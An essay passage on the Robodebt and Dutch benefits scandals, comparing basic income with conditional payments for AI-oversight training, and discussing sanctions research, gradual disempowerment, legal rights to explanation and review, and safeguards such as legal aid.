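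Only the federal courts could force a general change. When Madeleine Masterton brought a case there in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, then obtained a declaration that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* reports that the same publicly funded service represented both women.

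| | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning inside government | August 2013 | Late 2014 |
| Outsiders who pursued it | A legal-aid lawyer, journalists and MPs | Volunteers, charities, tribunal members and legal-aid lawyers |
| Main knowledge they used | Benefit law and parents' cases | Benefit law, payslips and simple arithmetic |
| End of the practice | October 2019 | November 2019 |

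By then the government had claimed, without legal basis, at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Compensation has taken longer. The court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who want an individual assessment should start receiving payments in mid-2028, almost twelve years after the full launch.

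### What the people who complained were missing

A lack of expertise was not the main problem in either country. Averaging is easy to understand once explained, and an AI assistant in 2026 could probably spot the error from a debt letter and a few payslips. But it couldn't have made the department apply one person's successful appeal to everyone else.

Secure income seemed to help people challenge their debts. One Victoria Legal Aid client called herself privileged because she had a job when her debt arrived, and said people still on benefits were "powerless to do anything about it". The department could deduct the disputed money from their payments. Another woman's lawyer told The New Daily (2022) that she successfully challenged her debt but was so distrustful afterwards that she refused to claim support when the pandemic threatened her job.

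The commission also found that a minister, Alan Tudge, had used the media to discourage criticism of the scheme, the Goulburn Post reports. In a passage quoted by North Coast Voices, the commission called this an abuse of power, made worse because many of those affected depended on the department for their livelihood.

Independence mattered for the experts too. InDaily's *Key speaker set to front robodebt inquiry* (2023) reports that, months after Carney's five rulings, the government did not renew his tribunal appointment. Other members with fixed terms could easily have concluded that the rulings were the reason, though the timing doesn't prove it.

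These cases give one reason to support an unconditional income, though it has little to do with learning. When a payment doesn't depend on earnings or childcare bills, the payer has far fewer facts to get wrong. Robodebt couldn't have happened under a universal basic income, because there would have been no income test to apply.

### When the payer also judges the learning

A payment for learning requires officials to decide whether a course qualifies and whether the recipient attended and passed. The agency might be slow to approve a course that teaches people to challenge its decisions. If it used AI to mark the tests, a former benefits clerk who was learning to find AI errors could lose the payment because of the same kind of error.

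Governments usually enforce conditions on benefits through sanctions, which reduce or stop payments when someone breaks a rule. In 2022 Serena Pattaro and colleagues reviewed 94 quantitative studies of sanctions. Sanctions generally got people into work sooner, but the jobs tended to be worse or less stable, and some people left the labour force. The review also linked sanctions to hardship and poorer health, though fewer studies covered these outcomes, and they often couldn't show that sanctions were the cause.

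A British research project that ended in 2018 interviewed 481 people subject to welfare conditions, many of them more than once. It concluded that sanctions did little to motivate people to prepare for work and that some people withdrew from the welfare system. Interviews can't measure how common withdrawal is, but they help explain why a rule that looks effective in employment records can still harm people.

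None of this research tested sanctions for failing to learn how to check AI. If people responded in the same way, the threat of losing money would get more of them onto courses quickly, and many would pick the easiest course that satisfied the rule. The threat would also make them less willing to complain about the agency that decides whether they have complied.

### An unconditional income can be cut too

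A payer can still cut or cancel a transfer that has no conditions. Alaska's dividend has no work or learning requirement, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the payment fell to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that funding for the dividend is subject to the annual budget process, like other spending. In Ontario, a new government cancelled a three-year basic income pilot in 2018, the year after it began.

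Workers can protect themselves by striking, but recipients have no work to withhold. A strike by radiologists disrupts a hospital that day, while even a million people who object to a cut in their basic income can withhold only their votes. In *Beyond Redistribution*, Liu argues that basic income proposals leave workers asking for a share of the gains from automation after executives have decided what to automate. Liu would give workers a say in those decisions through unions, employee ownership and industry-wide bargaining.

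This is a good argument against treating a basic income as a substitute for power at work. It is a less convincing reason to prefer conditional payments, since a person paid to attend a course can't strike effectively either. Overseers could strike effectively if the law prohibited a hospital from using its AI system without them. Their bargaining power would then come from that law rather than from how the government paid for their training.

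Universality also gives recipients some protection. Robodebt affected a minority whom ministers could portray as cheats. A wrongful cut to everybody's income would affect most voters, who would be much harder to blame.

### States that live on AI revenue

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that votes may not be enough, because states have served their citizens partly out of a need for their money and work. Citizens pay taxes, staff the offices and courts, and serve in the police and army, where they can refuse orders. If AI does this work and generates most of the revenue, a government loses several reasons to keep its people educated and content.

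On this account, a basic income could make the problem worse. It would make up for lost wages by making everyone depend on the state. The government would gain economic influence over citizens just as it stopped depending on them and they lost their influence over it.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about money in their 2025 essay series, The Intelligence Curse. They expect AI revenue to weaken a government's reasons to invest in schools even more than oil revenue does, because AI doesn't run out. They also doubt that governments would introduce a generous basic income, since a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for one might fall behind its rivals.

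Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource-rich states can treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has shared the proceeds widely. But Drago and Laine argue that few countries have institutions like Norway's, and that Oman's rulers spent money on their people partly because they feared revolt, a fear that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove.

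Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. They do little paid work, but because they vote, democratic governments are usually reluctant to cut their pensions. This is only partly reassuring, because a state that pays pensions today still depends on other people's labour.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, disputes how far people would lose power. It argues that even if wages disappear, the income from AI would by default go to the people who own the machines. Politicians and company heads with trustworthy AI advisers would see their own loss of power coming and could cooperate to prevent it. The critique argues that a small group is more likely to end up with most of the power. It estimates that a scenario in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what their owners want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power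 or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

That is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control. But somebody who owns no shares and lives on a basic income would lose influence whether or not the objection is right.

The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI helping people to understand and defend their interests. Robodebt gives mixed evidence on this. Courts, journalists and voters eventually ended it and got money back, but its unfairness was public knowledge by January 2017, and the government defended it for almost three more years even though it still needed its citizens' taxes.

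### Whether cash makes people more active citizens

There is little evidence that the security of a basic income leads recipients to take a greater part in public life, where they might help to protect the program. David Broockman and colleagues found that OpenResearch's payments of $1,000 a month barely changed recipients' political views or participation.

Recipients in Finland's experiment reported more trust in other people than the comparison group did, averaging 6.8 out of 10 compared with 6.3, and somewhat more trust in politicians and the courts. But only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey, so the two groups of respondents may have differed in other ways.

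Transfers may take a generation to affect voting. Randall Akee and colleagues followed families in North Carolina after the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians began sharing casino profits among its members. Children from the poorer families became more likely to vote as adults, while their parents' voting didn't change. A temporary payment to poor households in Uruguay had a more immediate political effect, making recipients 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government that paid them. Recipients may have judged correctly that the government served them well, but gratitude could also make people slower to criticise a payer.

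Voting and trust are poor measures of whether recipients challenge decisions. Someone can vote in every election and never appeal against a wrong decision, and a person who trusts the benefits office more may be less likely to check its letters for mistakes.

### Rights to an explanation and to human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so a benefits claimant's protection depends a lot on how the government drafts it.

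The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how, so giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects someone. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The article doesn't entitle people to have a person reconsider the decision. They may not be able to rely on the right to an explanation until December 2027, when the main rules for these systems are now due to start.

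Neither law clearly covers both scandals. Dutch officials checked the selected applications by hand, so the tax authority could have argued that its decisions were not solely automated. A 2023 ruling on credit scores makes that argument harder when the person deciding relies heavily on the machine's output. A scheme like Robodebt in Europe would probably fall under the GDPR, but perhaps not under the AI Act, which isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

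How useful an explanation is also depends on what the reader knows. "We averaged your annual income" is clear and true, but a recipient could accept it without realising that the law required fortnightly figures. A neighbour who once worked as a benefits clerk could point out the error.

### Which safeguards would help most

Funded legal help has the best record in these cases. National Legal Aid's *Robodebt report highlights the connection between the public good and legal assistance* (2023) credits Victoria Legal Aid's test cases with A$1.76 billion in refunded and cancelled debts. Other campaigners and a class action contributed, but a few lawyers achieved what hundreds of separate appeals had not. Governments fund most legal aid and can cut it, which is a reason to set its budget for several years at a time.

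Technical help can make individual appeals easier. The Turing Way describes an automated template that activists against Robodebt built for challenging debts. To challenge systems more complicated than Robodebt's income averaging, outsiders would also need access to the software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider having a body audit automated decisions. It also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal rulings so that later claimants and lawyers could use them.

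Setting a payment in law protects recipients from an official's whim, but the law itself can be part of the problem, as it was with the Dutch allowance. A better statute would include a hardship clause, limit repayment to the amount overpaid and stop deductions during a dispute. The commission recommended this last protection for Australian debts. It would be especially valuable for a basic income, because people could challenge the payer without losing the money they live on.

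A conditional payment would also need someone other than the payer to approve courses and mark tests. Formal independence may not be enough. Australia's Ombudsman was independent of the benefits department, but it relied on the department's explanations and let department staff contribute heavily to a 2017 report, which concluded that the system raised accurate debts. Ministers cited that report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was sound. An examining body would need its own experts, the power to demand documents, and members whose reappointment doesn't depend on the department they might have to criticize.
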